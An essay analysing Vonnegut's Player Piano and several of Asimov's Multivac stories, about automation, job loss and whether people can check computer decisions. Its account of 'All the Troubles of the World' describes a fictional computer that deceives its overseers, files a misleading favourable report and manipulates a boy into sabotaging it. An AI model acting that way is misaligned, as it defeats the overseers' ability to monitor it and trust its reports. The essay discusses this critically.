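*Player Piano* (Vonnegut, 1952) is set ten years after a third world war and follows Paul Proteus, the thirty-five-year-old manager of the Ilium Works, a factory complex in upstate New York. Paul has the highest income in town and everybody expects him to rise further, but his job leaves him "annoyed, bored, or queasy", and he keeps a bottle of whisky under the papers in his desk.

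### General Electric and the recorded machinist

Vonnegut began working in public relations for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, in 1947. According to Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (2019), he spent much of his time there listening to scientists' plans for the future. After three years he had sold enough magazine stories to resign and start the novel. He later called it "a lampoon on GE", in a passage reprinted on a course blog, *weeks 12 player piano* (2016).

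Vonnegut got the idea for *Player Piano* from a milling machine that ran on punched cards, which he remembered an engineer at General Electric developing, in an interview quoted in Morse's *Sensational Implications*. Milling-machine operators were among the best-paid machinists in the world, and this machine did the job as well as most of them. Vonnegut also found looms and spinning machines that worked the same way. He didn't think the engineers were wicked, and he said in 1973 that letting a little box make the decisions made sense to him, but he was sorry for the people "who got their dignity from their jobs".

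The machinist in the novel is Rudy Hertz. Thirteen years before the story opens, Paul and two other new graduates visited a machine shop and asked the foreman for his best man. They used equipment connected to the controls of Rudy's lathe to record him turning a shaft for a small electric motor, then took him across the street for a beer. Rudy did not quite understand what the equipment was for, but he was pleased to be chosen. The recording became a small loop of magnetic tape. Paul can play it to a bank of fifty lathes to make them all repeat Rudy's movements from that afternoon, and the Works no longer needs Rudy.

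The roboticist Robin Murphy, in a radio interview on WMRA's website (2023), compares this with robots that learn by demonstration. The technique existed in Vonnegut's day, when General Electric built a system called record-playback in the late 1940s. Manufacturers mostly chose numerical control instead, in which a programmer works out the tool's path from a drawing.

Asimov's cotton buyers keep their jobs because they can't explain what they feel in a tuft of cotton. Rudy doesn't have to explain his skill, because the tape copies his movements directly. But the tape can't correct the next cut after a bad one, as a machinist would, so it repeats the same movements on lathes that are wearing out. When the novel opens, the bank of lathes is producing rejects. Paul learns this from a red light on a wall of meters, goes to look, and decides that he can do nothing about it. He has asked many times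 for permission to scrap the lathes, without success.

Vonnegut modelled the planning computer's name, EPICAC, on ENIAC. Morse notes that several critics also hear ipecac in it, a medicine that makes people vomit. Vonnegut had already used the name in a 1950 story, summarised in Morse's *Repetition and Generalities*, about a computer that writes love poems and destroys itself because it cannot be human. The novel's EPICAC XIV has no feelings and produces only figures.

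The novel also names Norbert Wiener. Paul's secretary, Katharine Finch, admires his speech, which says that the First Industrial Revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. Paul tells her that Wiener said this in the 1940s. He adds that a third revolution may have started with machines that devalue human thinking, and that he hopes he won't live to see the end of it. Morse cites the critic David Hughes, who thinks that Vonnegut drew on *The Human Use of Human Beings* rather than the more technical *Cybernetics*. Before *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out, Wiener was already raising the worry behind it with the unions. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he offered Reuther copies of the relevant chapters.

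### How the country runs

The war created the system. With the workers away at the front, managers and engineers learned to run factories almost without them, and industry merged into a single coordinated whole. The workers who came home found that machines had taken their jobs. They rioted, and the government jailed thousands of them under new antisabotage laws.

EPICAC XIV, in Carlsbad Caverns, New Mexico, calculates how many refrigerators the economy can absorb and what they should cost. Headquarters sends each plant its orders, and Paul relays Ilium's to his deputy, Lawson Shepherd. Shepherd sets the welding machines in Building 58 to make the required number of refrigerator backs and then stop. None of the people who handle the figure has any reason to ask whether it is right.

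EPICAC XIV also plans the workforce. It calculates how many engineers, managers and civil servants the country will need, what intelligence score separates the useful people from the rest, and how many of the rest the country can support and at what pay.

Other computers, called personnel machines, then match people to jobs. Every college graduate receives a diploma and a graph called the Achievement and Aptitude Profile, and only the graph matters. It rates the graduate on theory, administration, creativity and personality, in unexplained units. Clerks transfer the ratings to a punched card, and a personnel machine accepts or rejects the card for each type of job.

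People who can't earn a living by doing something better than a machine must choose between the army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. Soldiers get no firearms until they are overseas. The Corps repairs roads and drains with far more people than the work requires. On a bridge, Paul comes across about forty men who are watching one of them pat tar and gravel into a hole two feet wide.

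Ewing Halyard, a State Department official, explains the economic system to the Shah of Bratpuhr, a foreign spiritual leader touring the country. The Shah calls it "Communism", which Halyard hotly denies. Companies are still private, he says, and a committee of business leaders coordinates them to avoid the waste of competition. The government taxes the part of industry's income that once went to wages and redistributes it. Asimov also kept private owners and took away most of their decisions, but he said little about the workers. Vonnegut's Shah asks who owns the slaves he has seen along the road. When Halyard insists that they are citizens, the Shah concludes that "citizen" is the American word for slave.

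These citizens can vote, and they have elected President Jonathan Lynn, a handsome man who came to the White House straight from a three-hour television programme and earns three times Halyard's salary. He dedicates EPICAC XIV by reading a speech someone else wrote, and he mispronounces "chaos". Watching him, Halyard realises that politics now has little to do with government, because EPICAC XIV and a national board do the planning and the personnel machines fill the important posts. He finds this reassuring, and thinks with horror of the days when any boy might grow up to be President and then had to run the country.

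### Why nobody questions EPICAC XIV

A team of engineers with enough time could presumably retrace how EPICAC XIV arrived at its figure for refrigerators. Vonnegut describes its growth as "intelligence bought by the foot and pound and kilowatt", and nothing in the novel suggests a mystery like the one Vincent Silver's staff cannot solve. But no one in the novel has the job of retracing the figure. Paul runs a factory, Halyard escorts visitors, and the President makes speeches.

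Judging EPICAC's results is harder, because managers measure only costs, output and rejects. At a dinner for the district's engineers, Paul says in a talk on industrial progress that he would like to estimate how much boredom the Second Industrial Revolution has spared people, but there is no unit for it. Baer, the chief engineer, replies that he can measure rejects. Paul's old friend Ed Finnerty, who has just resigned from an important post in Washington, points out that drug addiction, alcoholism and suicide have all risen along with the number of vacuum tubes. Paul tells him he can't prove a logical connection, and Kroner, the head of the Eastern Division, says any connection is too weak to concern the people in the room.

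Paul is right that two rising curves don't prove a connection, especially after a war. But Finnerty asks only that somebody look into it, and the conversation moves on to a checkers match. The managers already collect detailed figures on every weld, so they could study why people kill themselves if they thought it was part of their job.

The engineers don't check the figures that please them either. At the same dinner, Kroner says that one horsepower equals the work of about twenty-two men, and that a large steel-mill motor can therefore do more work than all the slaves in the United States at the time of the Civil War. There were about four million slaves in 1860. By Kroner's ratio, they equal roughly 180,000 horsepower, or 75,000 if the motor runs twenty-four hours a day and the slaves worked ten. No steel mill of the 1950s had a motor anywhere near that size. Vonnegut may not have done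 the sum, but a room full of engineers with doctorates could easily have done it, and Paul only remarks that the figure is interesting.

Paul eventually takes his doubts to Kroner, in the study at Kroner's home. He talks about the misery across the river, where the people without work live, and about the threat of revolution, hoping that Kroner will prove him wrong. Kroner admits that he doesn't know the answers, tells Paul to keep to his own side of the river, and treats the conversation as a test of loyalty, with a promotion at stake. In Asimov's story, Byerley gets a civil reply because he asks his question as head of the world government, while Paul is a senior manager whose question counts against him.

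Some people can override the machines. An essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) points out that one manager ignores the poor test scores of another manager's son, telling him he has the right blood in his veins. Paul also breaks the rules when he lets Finnerty wander through the plant without a guard. The managers make such exceptions for one another, but Bud Calhoun, who needs one far more, can't get one.

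### Checker Charley and the loose connection

After the dinner the engineers gather to watch Paul defend his title as checkers champion of the country club. His challenger is Fred Berringer, a young engineer whose friends wheel in a steel box as tall as a man. Berringer's father, one of the best computer designers in the country, built the machine, which is called Checker Charley. Fred only has to make the moves it indicates with coloured lights.

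Paul concedes before the first move, because the machine "can't make a mistake". Finnerty, who has had his head in the back of the cabinet, bets fifty dollars on Paul and persuades him to play. Paul takes two pieces without penalty and assumes the machine has a grand strategy he hasn't yet understood. When he exchanges one piece for three, Berringer protests that something must be wrong, since a machine in working order could not lose. Then smoke pours from the cabinet and the machine burns up.

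Finnerty had noticed a loose connection and kept quiet. Baer had looked into the same cabinet, but he was admiring the memory tape. Morse remarks that the machine's defeat is no defeat for automation, and he is right, since the machine might well have beaten Paul if the wire had been tight. Vonnegut is interested in how the players interpret the evidence. Paul watches the machine play badly, on a board where anyone can count the pieces, and takes its blunders for depth. Susan Calvin reasons in much the same way when she decides that the surplus steel is part of a plan. Paul's mistake cannot last, because a checkers game ends after half an hour and somebody has won. EPICAC XIV's planning has no such end point, so a similar mistake about it could go uncorrected.

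### Bud Calhoun and Halyard lose their jobs

Bud Calhoun manages the petroleum terminal at Ilium and spends most of his time inventing gadgets. One of them runs the terminal better than he does. The company gives him a five-hundred-dollar prize from its suggestion scheme, then abolishes his job classification and dismisses him along with seventy-one others who do the same work elsewhere.

Bud obviously belongs in a design laboratory, as Paul says, but Bud's aptitude test results show no talent for design. He has written to his university three times asking for a check of his grades, and each time he has received another copy of the same graph. When he tries to see Kroner, the secretary has Personnel run his card through the machines while she waits on the phone, then tells him that Kroner has meetings all month.

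In these appeals, the disputed card is the only evidence that counts. Bud is clearly a capable designer, since his car talks, his pipeline controls work and his latest machine has just replaced seventy-two people, but there is no way to enter any of this. Katharine and Paul sympathise with him, but neither can hire him. If Paul put him down as a lubrication engineer, the machines would reject the entry because Ilium has already filled its only such post.

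Bud keeps inventing even though he is now a victim himself. While he waits in the office, he notices that it takes three people six minutes to admit a visitor, so he designs a box with buttons and coloured lights that would take over the biggest part of Katharine's job. He argues that a strict policy needs no thought, so a machine may as well apply it. Paul suggests pinning a note to the guardhouse wall. Bud agrees that this would work but is disappointed in Paul. Bud and Katharine have been courting, and he can't understand why she starts to cry.

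The same kind of record ruins Halyard, who has spent the whole novel defending the system. A check of the files shows that he never met the physical education requirement for his bachelor's degree at Cornell. Without that degree his master's and doctorate are invalid, and without a doctorate he has no right to his rank or salary. He goes back to Cornell to make up the credit but fails the test, which is given by the football coach, who has kept a letter Halyard once wrote complaining about the team's behaviour.

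The finding is accurate, and anybody could confirm it from the file in a few minutes. It is also absurd, because a missed gym requirement has no bearing on whether a man can escort foreign dignitaries, but under the rule nobody is free to say so. Only the coach has any discretion, and he uses it to get revenge, so having a person in the procedure does not help Halyard.

### The Shah's two questions

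At the dedication of EPICAC XIV, the Shah turns his back on the President, kneels in front of the machine and recites a riddle about silver bells, maidens and tigers' teeth. His people believe that an all-wise god will come one day and that they will recognise him by his answer to the riddle. The machine hums but does not answer. The Shah gets up, disappointed, and later calls the machine a *baku*, a false god, after the mud and straw figures that a neighbouring tribe makes.

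The Americans think the Shah is mad. The President explains that you have to punch in the questions and read the answers off a tape, then worries that he may be wrong and looks to the chief engineer. The riddle cannot test EPICAC, since nobody entered it, but the Shah is the only person in the cavern who tries to judge the machine by a standard independent of it and its makers. The President has just told the crowd that EPICAC is as far above the wisest man who ever lived as that man is above a worm, and the Shah is checking that claim in the only way he knows.

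Vonnegut shows the limits of the Shah's wisdom. When Halyard asks how the tribe with the mud figures is doing, the interpreter replies that they all died of cholera last spring. Cholera spreads through dirty water, and a country with EPICAC XIV would probably have clean water.

Later Halyard offers the Shah American engineers to modernise his country. Before they begin, the Shah wants Halyard to ask EPICAC what people are for. Morse finds this question in all of Vonnegut's fiction, up to his last novel. Halyard could have the question punched on a tape, but the planners have no measure by which an answer could be right or wrong. They have told EPICAC how to match goods and workers to an economy, and their figures leave out what work does for the person who does it.

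### The revolt and the soda machine

Opposition to the machines centres on the Ghost Shirt Society. James Lasher, a minister who trained as an anthropologist, leads it with Finnerty and a professor named von Neumann. The name comes from the Ghost Dance movement of 1890, whose followers on the Great Plains wore shirts they believed would stop bullets. Paul's superiors order him to infiltrate the Society. Its members drug him, make him their official leader because of his famous father, and send out letters in his name. He is largely a figurehead for the rebels, as Lynn is for the government.

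The police capture Paul, and the rising begins during his trial. In Ilium the crowd frees him and wrecks the Works. The Society had meant to destroy some machines and keep others, but its leaders can't control the crowd, which smashes the sewage plant as readily as the automatic lathes. The rest of the country mostly doesn't follow, troops surround the town, and EPICAC XIV keeps running, undamaged, in its cavern. Lasher admits that he never expected to win and that he acted for the record.

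The rioters have no leverage besides violence. Before the war they could have stopped production by staying at home, but Ilium no longer needs their labour, so the managers can wait outside the town for as long as they like. Writers on gradual disempowerment call the pressure on institutions to serve the people whose labour they need implicit alignment, and in the novel that pressure disappeared during the war.

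The leaders are less disappointed by the army's strength than by what Paul and Finnerty find as they walk through the ruins. At the railway station, a crowd has gathered around a broken vending machine for Orange-O, a drink that almost nobody except the country's industrial director can stomach. Bud Calhoun is repairing it with the help of a tall man who once mended Paul's car with a gasket cut from the sweatband of his hat. Paul paid him five dollars, which he said was the first money he had earned in five years. When the machine works again, the crowd cheers and queues up to buy the drink.

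Morse calls this a bitter irony, because Bud has become the machine's slave and is about to put himself out of work again. The Brazilian sociologist Rüdiger, in *Antropologia na era da máquina, ficção científica como sociologia aplicada* (2009), also sees the masses restoring the machine system with their own labour, and finds the ending resigned. He complains that Vonnegut gives no reason why people should control their own affairs beyond an irrational pride in being human. The Society's manifesto praises imperfection, frailty and inefficiency, more as a declaration of loyalty than as an argument.

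The crowd at the station is behaving more sensibly than either critic allows. For years the country has paid these people to watch one man fill a pothole, and now they have difficult manual work and an audience that appreciates it. They enjoyed mending Paul's car for the same reason. But repairing a machine is equally enjoyable whether it pumps water or replaces a machinist, so their enjoyment doesn't help them decide what to rebuild. The rebels have a list of things to destroy but no better way than Kroner's of judging what is left. The essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine similarly argues that the rebellion would only set up another hierarchy.

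### Wiener's complaint

Wiener, whom the novel quotes, disliked it. He wrote to Vonnegut's publisher to object to the use of living people's names, especially John von Neumann's for the professor in the Ghost Shirt Society. By later accounts, Vonnegut replied that the book was an indictment of science as people were then running it. This explains his purpose but doesn't address the complaint about names.

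The choice of name is odd, because the real von Neumann advised the military on weapons and would have been unlikely to lead a revolt against machines. Wiener, by contrast, refused such work. Strand recounts in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that in January 1947 Wiener cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it. She links this to Vonnegut's early story about an antiwar scientist called Professor Barnhouse.

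Wiener and Vonnegut largely agreed on the dangers of automation. But Wiener worried in 1950 that a small group would use machines to control everybody else, and hardly anyone in Ilium wants control for its own sake. Vonnegut's managers do harm mostly by being pleased with their results. Kroner, for example, is kind to his staff and sincerely believes he is living in a golden age.

### Jobs, usefulness and power

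For twenty years after it appeared, the novel looked like a bad forecast. The Wilson Quarterly's *Technology's Revenge* notes that between the Second World War and the early 1970s, the advanced economies were extremely good at creating well-paid jobs for people of average skill and education, the jobs Vonnegut expected automation to destroy. Economists had never taken fears about automation seriously, and they felt that events had proved them right.

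One episode in the novel counts against Vonnegut's idea that automation leaves people without work. Engineers open an automated bar in Ilium, with coin machines, conveyor belts, germ-killing lamps and seats designed for the average man. Within a week or so the novelty wears off, and somebody opens a dusty, badly lit Victorian saloon almost next door, with a bartender who probably cheats. It is an immediate success. If people will pay to be served by a person, cheaper goods leave them with more money to spend on such service, and some of the Reeks and Wrecks should find work providing it. Economists generally answer fears of mass unemployment with this argument, and Vonnegut avoids it by having EPICAC XIV fix in advance how much of everything people may buy.

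His defenders answer that the book is about more than employment. Lasher says that people learned over generations to value themselves by their economic usefulness, which somebody has now taken away from them. Nobody in Homestead, the district across the river, goes hungry. When the Shah visits a typical family, the wife is washing clothes in a tub because her ultrasonic washer has broken down, and she doesn't mind, since it gives her something to do. Electric Literature compares the Corps with a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, and objects that either would keep people alive without giving them anything to live for.

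That objection assumes that people need a paid job to feel useful. Many pensioners, parents and volunteers feel useful without one, but they have usually chosen their position or know that it will end. A man in the Corps has not chosen his and has no end to look forward to. The claim about power depends less on psychology. Homestead's residents have free speech and the vote, but the officials they elect don't decide anything important, and the managers would lose nothing if the residents all stopped work. This is relative disempowerment, in which people remain materially comfortable but lose their influence over decisions. The prosperity of the 1950s and 1960s is not evidence against the claim, because employers then still needed workers and had to bargain with them.

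More recent forecasts of job losses have been no more dependable. Electric Literature cites a 2018 Brookings Institution survey in which estimates of the share of jobs at risk ranged from 14 to 54 per cent. Studies of what has happened since chatbots came into use have found smaller effects. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The same year Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

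The two results can both be true. Average pay and hours in an occupation may hardly move while firms hire fewer beginners, and the Danish records stop in 2024. The American comparison is also weaker evidence of cause, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. The researchers tried to remove this effect by comparing workers within the same firm. Neither study found job losses on the scale of those in Vonnegut's Homestead.

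The affected occupations include software development, which in 1952 would have put these young workers on Paul's side of the river. In *The novel, Player Piano, started the familiar discordant tune on the rise*, from Robotics Through Science Fiction, Murphy counts the loss of white-collar jobs among the things Vonnegut foresaw. In the novel, displaced professionals earn more degrees to compete for the remaining posts, until even an estate agent needs a doctorate. Bud Calhoun loses the fourth-highest-paid job in Ilium and offers to take a lower grade, but the lower grades are full.

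## Asimov's Multivac stories, 1955 to 1961: checks that are empty, forgotten or faked

The voters in *Player Piano* still elect a President, although he decides nothing. In Isaac Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), the government computer Multivac has taken over the election as well. Multivac appears in more than a dozen of Asimov's stories, published between 1955 and 1983. He adapted the name from UNIVAC, which he thought meant a machine with one vacuum tube, although it stands for Universal Automatic Computer.

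Multivac is half a mile long in "Franchise" and ten miles long in "Jokester" (1956), and by 1958 it fills Washington. Asimov admitted in his 1986 collection *Robot Dreams* that he could only picture a larger computer as one with "more and more vacuum tubes heaved into it". Its duties grow too, from elections to the economy, crime and war. Asimov does not give it the First Law that restrains his robots, so people have to protect themselves by checking what it does.

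### UNIVAC and the 1952 election

Asimov had a real event to start from. On 4 November 1952 the television network CBS used a UNIVAC computer to forecast the presidential election between the Republican Dwight Eisenhower and the Democrat Adlai Stevenson. The computer was in Philadelphia, at the offices of its maker, Remington Rand, while the reporter Charles Collingwood sat at a dummy console in the New York studio.

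The program started with the vote it expected in each city and county, based on past elections, according to IEEE-USA InSight. When a county reported, the program calculated how far the result differed from the expected vote and applied the same difference to places that had not yet reported. If counties that usually gave the Republicans 45 per cent were giving Eisenhower 52, it would add about seven points to the usual Republican share elsewhere. Newspapers had long used similar methods to forecast from early returns, and Chinoy (2010), in *Battle of the Brains*, a dissertation on that election night, sees no sharp break between those forecasts and UNIVAC's. UNIVAC differed mainly in speed, and could multiply more than fifty times as fast as a punched-card calculator.

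MIT Technology Review's *Picking the President* reports that at 8.30 p.m. the computer forecast 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson, and put the odds of Eisenhower winning at 100 to 1. WRVO (2012), a public radio station, reports that officials had counted just over three million votes by then, about a twentieth of the final total. The printout gave the odds as "00 to 1" because the programmers had left no room for a third digit.

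The polls had pointed to a close race, and the broadcasters remembered 1948, when they had predicted a landslide for Thomas Dewey and Truman won. Remington Rand's staff concluded that the program was wrong and altered it. On air, Collingwood asked UNIVAC for a prediction and got no reply. Eisenhower won by 442 electoral votes to 89, so the forecast that viewers never saw was off by four electoral votes. After midnight Art Draper of Remington Rand said on air, "It was right. We were wrong. Next year we'll believe it," and apologised for not trusting the machine.

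Accounts differ on who held the forecast back. WRVO says it was most likely the programmers, while Bochannek (2012), in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*, finds it unclear whether it was Remington Rand or CBS. In Maryland Today's *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*, Chinoy calls the usual version, with a wise machine and foolish humans, "cartoon-like". The Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024) says Remington Rand's publicity did much to spread that version. It adds that NBC's own computer, the Monrobot, also predicted an Eisenhower win.

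The staff who distrusted UNIVAC had good reasons. They had little time to retrace the program's working, so they judged its result against the polls, the best independent standard available. The check failed because the polls were wrong. Draper's promise to believe the machine next time was less well reasoned than their caution, because one good forecast is a poor guide to the next. According to IEEE-USA InSight, somebody had even given the computer incorrect returns from Massachusetts, so its accuracy was probably partly luck. Nobody had to rely on the polls or the program for long, because officials were still counting the votes.

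### "Franchise": an election with one voter

In "Franchise", published in the magazine *If* in August 1955, nobody counts votes any more. An old man named Matthew explains to his granddaughter Linda that counting sometimes took all night and people were impatient, so they invented machines that compared the first few votes with those from the same places in earlier years. This is close to what UNIVAC did in 1952. The machines grew bigger and needed fewer votes, until Multivac needed only one voter.

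In 2008 Multivac picks Matthew's son-in-law, Norman Muller, a clerk in a small department store in Bloomington, Indiana. A Secret Service agent named Handley moves into the house, and the government cuts off newspapers and television so that nobody can influence Norman. On election day technicians connect him to instruments that record his heartbeat, blood pressure, sweat and brain waves, and read him Multivac's questions for nearly three hours. Afterwards he remembers only one, about the price of eggs. Multivac uses his answers and its own files to calculate the result of every national, state and local contest. The technicians won't tell Norman who won, but he goes home proud of having voted on the nation's behalf.

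Multivac is not checked in any way. Most details of how it works are secret, and Norman has to sign a promise never to reveal the questions or his answers. The senior technician warns him that the questions may make no sense even to the staff. Norman would like to refuse, but his wife talks him out of it, and once the government has announced his name it is too late.

No one can judge the result because there is nothing to compare it with. Norman asks Handley whether Multivac could make a mistake, and Handley admits that it could. His example is a voter who died of a stroke in 1993, two hours before an agent was due to notify him. He doesn't mention that Multivac might elect the wrong candidate without anyone knowing. The government could hold an ordinary vote in a few counties and compare the totals with Multivac's, just as the 1952 returns could be compared with UNIVAC's forecast on election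 night, but no one in the story suggests it.

Norman's answers add very little to what Multivac already knows. The margin of error of a random sample is roughly one divided by the square root of the sample size. This gives about 3 percentage points for a thousand voters, 10 points for a hundred, and 100 points for one, so a single voter chosen at random would give no useful information. Multivac can do better only if it already knows how Norman's opinions relate to everybody else's, and the technician confirms that it has most of the information it needs before Norman sits down. Handley says Multivac chose Norman as the most representative American, but to know that he is typical it must already know a good deal about what Americans think. It might know that his background and habits are typical and still need his answers to learn his present mood.

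The public nevertheless holds the voter responsible. People still curse the "MacComber vote" of 1988, named after a farmer Multivac questioned before a bad President took office, and Norman has cursed it himself. His wife assures him that Multivac is responsible. Norman will take the blame for thousands of results that nobody has shown him, unlike an official in ordinary delegation, who could at least have read the decision he signs for.

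Matthew complains that he might want to "vote cockeyed just for the pleasure of it". Counting votes also gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, because they can watch the count, ask for a second one and get the same answer. Multivac gives them no such reason, however accurate it is, even if it allows for cockeyed votes and elects the same people at less cost. The country has not got the benefits it hoped for either. Matthew points out that politicians campaign more than ever, guessing which state the voter will come from.

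### "The Feeling of Power": nobody can do the sum

In "The Feeling of Power", which *If* published in February 1958, people have forgotten how to calculate. Unlike the technicians in "Franchise", they could not follow a calculation even if the government let them see it. Asimov does not name Multivac here, but Earth is at war with the planet Deneb, as in a later Multivac story. Computers direct both sides' missiles and defences, and the war has reached a stalemate.

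Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, has taught himself arithmetic by rebuilding ancient computers as a hobby and imitating what they do. Shuman, a senior programmer, presents him to a general and a congressman. Asked to multiply 17 by 23, Aub works out 17 times 3 on paper, one digit at a time, and gets 51. He works out 17 times 2 the same way, writes the 34 one place to the left, and adds the two to get 391. The general says this is too complicated to be anything but a trick. He gives Aub 5,738 times 7,239, waits impatiently, then checks the answer, 41,537,382, on his own pocket computer and finds it is right.

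The two visitors check Aub's answers against a computer's, because they have no other standard. When the congressman asks Aub how he knows that seven times three is twenty-one, Aub replies that it has always been twenty-one on the computer. Later the head of the West European computer combine worries that a human mind, unlike a computer, may not give the same answer twice, but nobody considers that a computer could give the same wrong answer every time.

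Testing a computer's product would take very little skill. Bookkeepers used to check multiplications by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until one digit is left. In Aub's multiplication, 5,738 reduces to 5 and 7,239 to 3. Their product is 15, which reduces to 6, and so does 41,537,382. The check takes a few seconds and misses about one random error in nine. A person who knows it can test a computer's product without following how the computer reached it.

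The skill is also easy to recover. The congressman learns Aub's method in about a week and then teaches it to the President. The computers now in use are harder to understand. When the President asks how anyone can know how a computer works, the congressman explains that people designed only the simple early ones, before computers began to design better computers. Aub learned from those early computers, and he cannot understand the machines that run the war, just as the makers of the Machines of 1950 could not understand theirs.

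The government wants to save money on its computers, so it has no interest in checking them. The general expects to build warships without computers in a fifth of the time and at a tenth of the cost. He also hopes to put a man or two inside each missile to steer it by arithmetic, since "A man is much more dispensable than a computer." Aub, who had hoped that his discovery would help people, kills himself. At the graveside, Shuman reflects that he can multiply nine by seven without a computer, and enjoys the feeling of power that gives the story its title.

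The general's plan would probably fail. Shuman takes five minutes to divide 27 by 13 to six decimal places, and at that speed a course calculation with a thousand such divisions would take more than eighty hours. People who relearn arithmetic can in principle follow a computer's working, but Wiener's 1960 objection still applies, because the missile will have landed long before they finish. Spot-checking a few results would work better, but the story's officials never think of it.

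Asimov wrote in 1986 that he had set pocket computers in the far future and seen them arrive about a decade after the story. He added that the decline of ordinary arithmetic had become "a real concern of educators". The story's Earth is still an exaggeration. Schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators, and a country would have to stop teaching it for a couple of generations before a congressman could mistake long multiplication for a trick. People could more realistically lose a skill that only specialists use, because fewer teachers would have to retire before it disappeared.

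### "All the Troubles of the World": a warning from the machine itself

In Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (*Super-Science Fiction*, April 1958), Multivac holds files on four billion people. At eighteen everyone reports their most secret thoughts and deeds to it, and until then their parents report for them. In return, anyone can go to a public booth and ask it for advice. Each morning it calculates the probability that particular people will commit particular crimes, and officers called Corrections agents step in beforehand.

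Bernard Gulliman, who chairs the board in charge, receives a daily report six inches thick that no human could read. He wants to be the first chairman to finish his year in office without a single murder on Earth. His predecessor had eight. One morning, before he sees the report, his permanent staff, Ali Othman and Rafe Leemy, remove Multivac's warning that a man in Baltimore called Joseph Manners may be planning to destroy it. They expect an elected politician to get in the way.

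The probability rises with each measure they take against Manners, and falls only when they turn to his son:

| What Othman and Leemy do | Probability of the crime |
|---|---|
| Read the first report | 12.3% |
| Put Manners under observation, then under house arrest | 17.3% |
| Arrest and interrogate him | 22.4% |
| Order a search for his sixteen-year-old son, Ben | 19.6% |
| Send guards to catch Ben inside Multivac | under 4% |

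Othman remembers too late that a sixteen-year-old has no file of his own, so "Joseph Manners" could mean the son, Ben. Ben has asked at a booth how he can help his father, and Multivac has sent him to Washington with instructions to get past the guards and pull a small lever. This would burn out enough circuits to require a month of repairs. The guards seize him in time. Othman then works out that Multivac planned all of it. It chose the family because Ben looks like a messenger the guards know, and it named the father so that his arrest would send the boy for advice.

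The officials had feedback in the cybernetic sense, a number that rose whenever they did something wrong. They thought it measured Manners's intentions, but it actually measured the effect of their own actions. They also had evidence independent of Multivac, because their interrogators had probed Manners's mind and found no sign of a crime. Othman sensibly asked whether Multivac had gone crazy, but a telephone call about the missing boy interrupted him.

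Their normal work gives them little practice in doubting a prediction. Neither murder on Gulliman's list has a probability above 15 per cent. If agents watch the suspect and nobody dies, they may have prevented a murder, but at those odds there would have been no murder at least 85 times in 100 anyway. The total number of murders is a better test, since bodies can be counted without Multivac. Murder has almost disappeared, which is evidence that the system works but doesn't show whether any one suspect was guilty. Manners's own son tells him that Multivac doesn't make mistakes.

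Gulliman, meanwhile, plans to have Multivac predict disease as well. He orders a study of whether it could take on the extra work. Multivac carries out the study and reports favourably, although it is arranging its own destruction that week. At the end Othman suggests that Multivac has become something like a living thing and is tired of carrying everyone's troubles. He types a question that nobody has asked it before, what it wants most for itself, and a card comes back reading "I want to die."

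The card comes from a machine that has just deceived the people reading it, so on its own it would prove little. Othman's reconstruction of the plot is stronger evidence, since it fits the choice of family and the instructions Ben received. Othman caught the plot only because Multivac had to report any threat to itself and record every answer it gave. He expects Multivac to learn to leave things out. The officials would then have no warning, since their only warning came from the machine they needed to watch.

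A boy with a convincing message can pull the lever and switch off a large part of Multivac, so overriding the computer is physically simple. But after fifty years of dependence on it, the people in charge could never have pulled the lever themselves. Gulliman is horrified at the thought of Multivac being out of action even briefly, because the government and the economy would collapse.

### "The Machine That Won the War": three officials and a coin

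Asimov returned to the war with Deneb in the October 1961 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*. Earth has just won, and crowds are cheering Multivac for directing the victory. Three men have slipped away from the celebration into Multivac's underground corridors, where John Henderson, the Chief Programmer, can no longer bear his guilt.

Henderson confesses that his data were worthless for the second half of the war. Commanders and managers exaggerated their successes and hid their failures, and Earth had lost its means of spying on the enemy. He could not tell anyone, because morale depended on faith in Multivac and he expected to lose his job if he spoke up. He adjusted the figures until they looked right, and in the end wrote down whatever he thought the computer needed.

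Max Jablonsky, who interpreted Multivac's results, is not shocked. The war had taken his best technicians and the new components were unreliable, so he knew the results would be wrong whatever Henderson put in. He changed them by intuition. He received three reports of unauthorised use of the Multivac Annex, where Henderson was preparing some of his invented data. Jablonsky would have caught him if he had investigated, but he ignored the reports because he thought nothing about Multivac mattered by then.

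Lamar Swift, the head of the government, received the final reports but never quite trusted them. He says he made every particularly hard decision by tossing a coin, which he calls an older and simpler computing device.

In most stories about powerful computers, a human official appears to be in charge while a machine makes the decisions. Asimov reverses this. The public believes that a machine directed the war, but three people quietly and successfully overrode Multivac, each thinking he was the only one. Henderson's and Jablonsky's efforts probably made little difference, however, because Swift made the harder decisions by tossing a coin, and the result did not depend on the report. Their work could have affected only the easier decisions, for which Swift may still have read what they gave him.

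Victory doesn't prove that any of them chose well. If winning had required Swift to call ten such decisions correctly, he would have had one chance in 1,024. More likely, many of the decisions were hard because the alternatives were about equally good, so a coin was as sensible as any other method and much quicker. Earth may also have won for reasons that had nothing to do with him.

In 1952 Remington Rand's staff changed a computer's election forecast because it looked wrong to them, much as Jablonsky changes Multivac's output in the story. The vote count showed that they had spoiled a correct answer. Jablonsky may have improved a bad one, but nobody can fight the Denebian war again with unaltered reports to find out. An observer could not have told the two cases apart at the time, because both changes rested on an expert's feeling about a surprising result.

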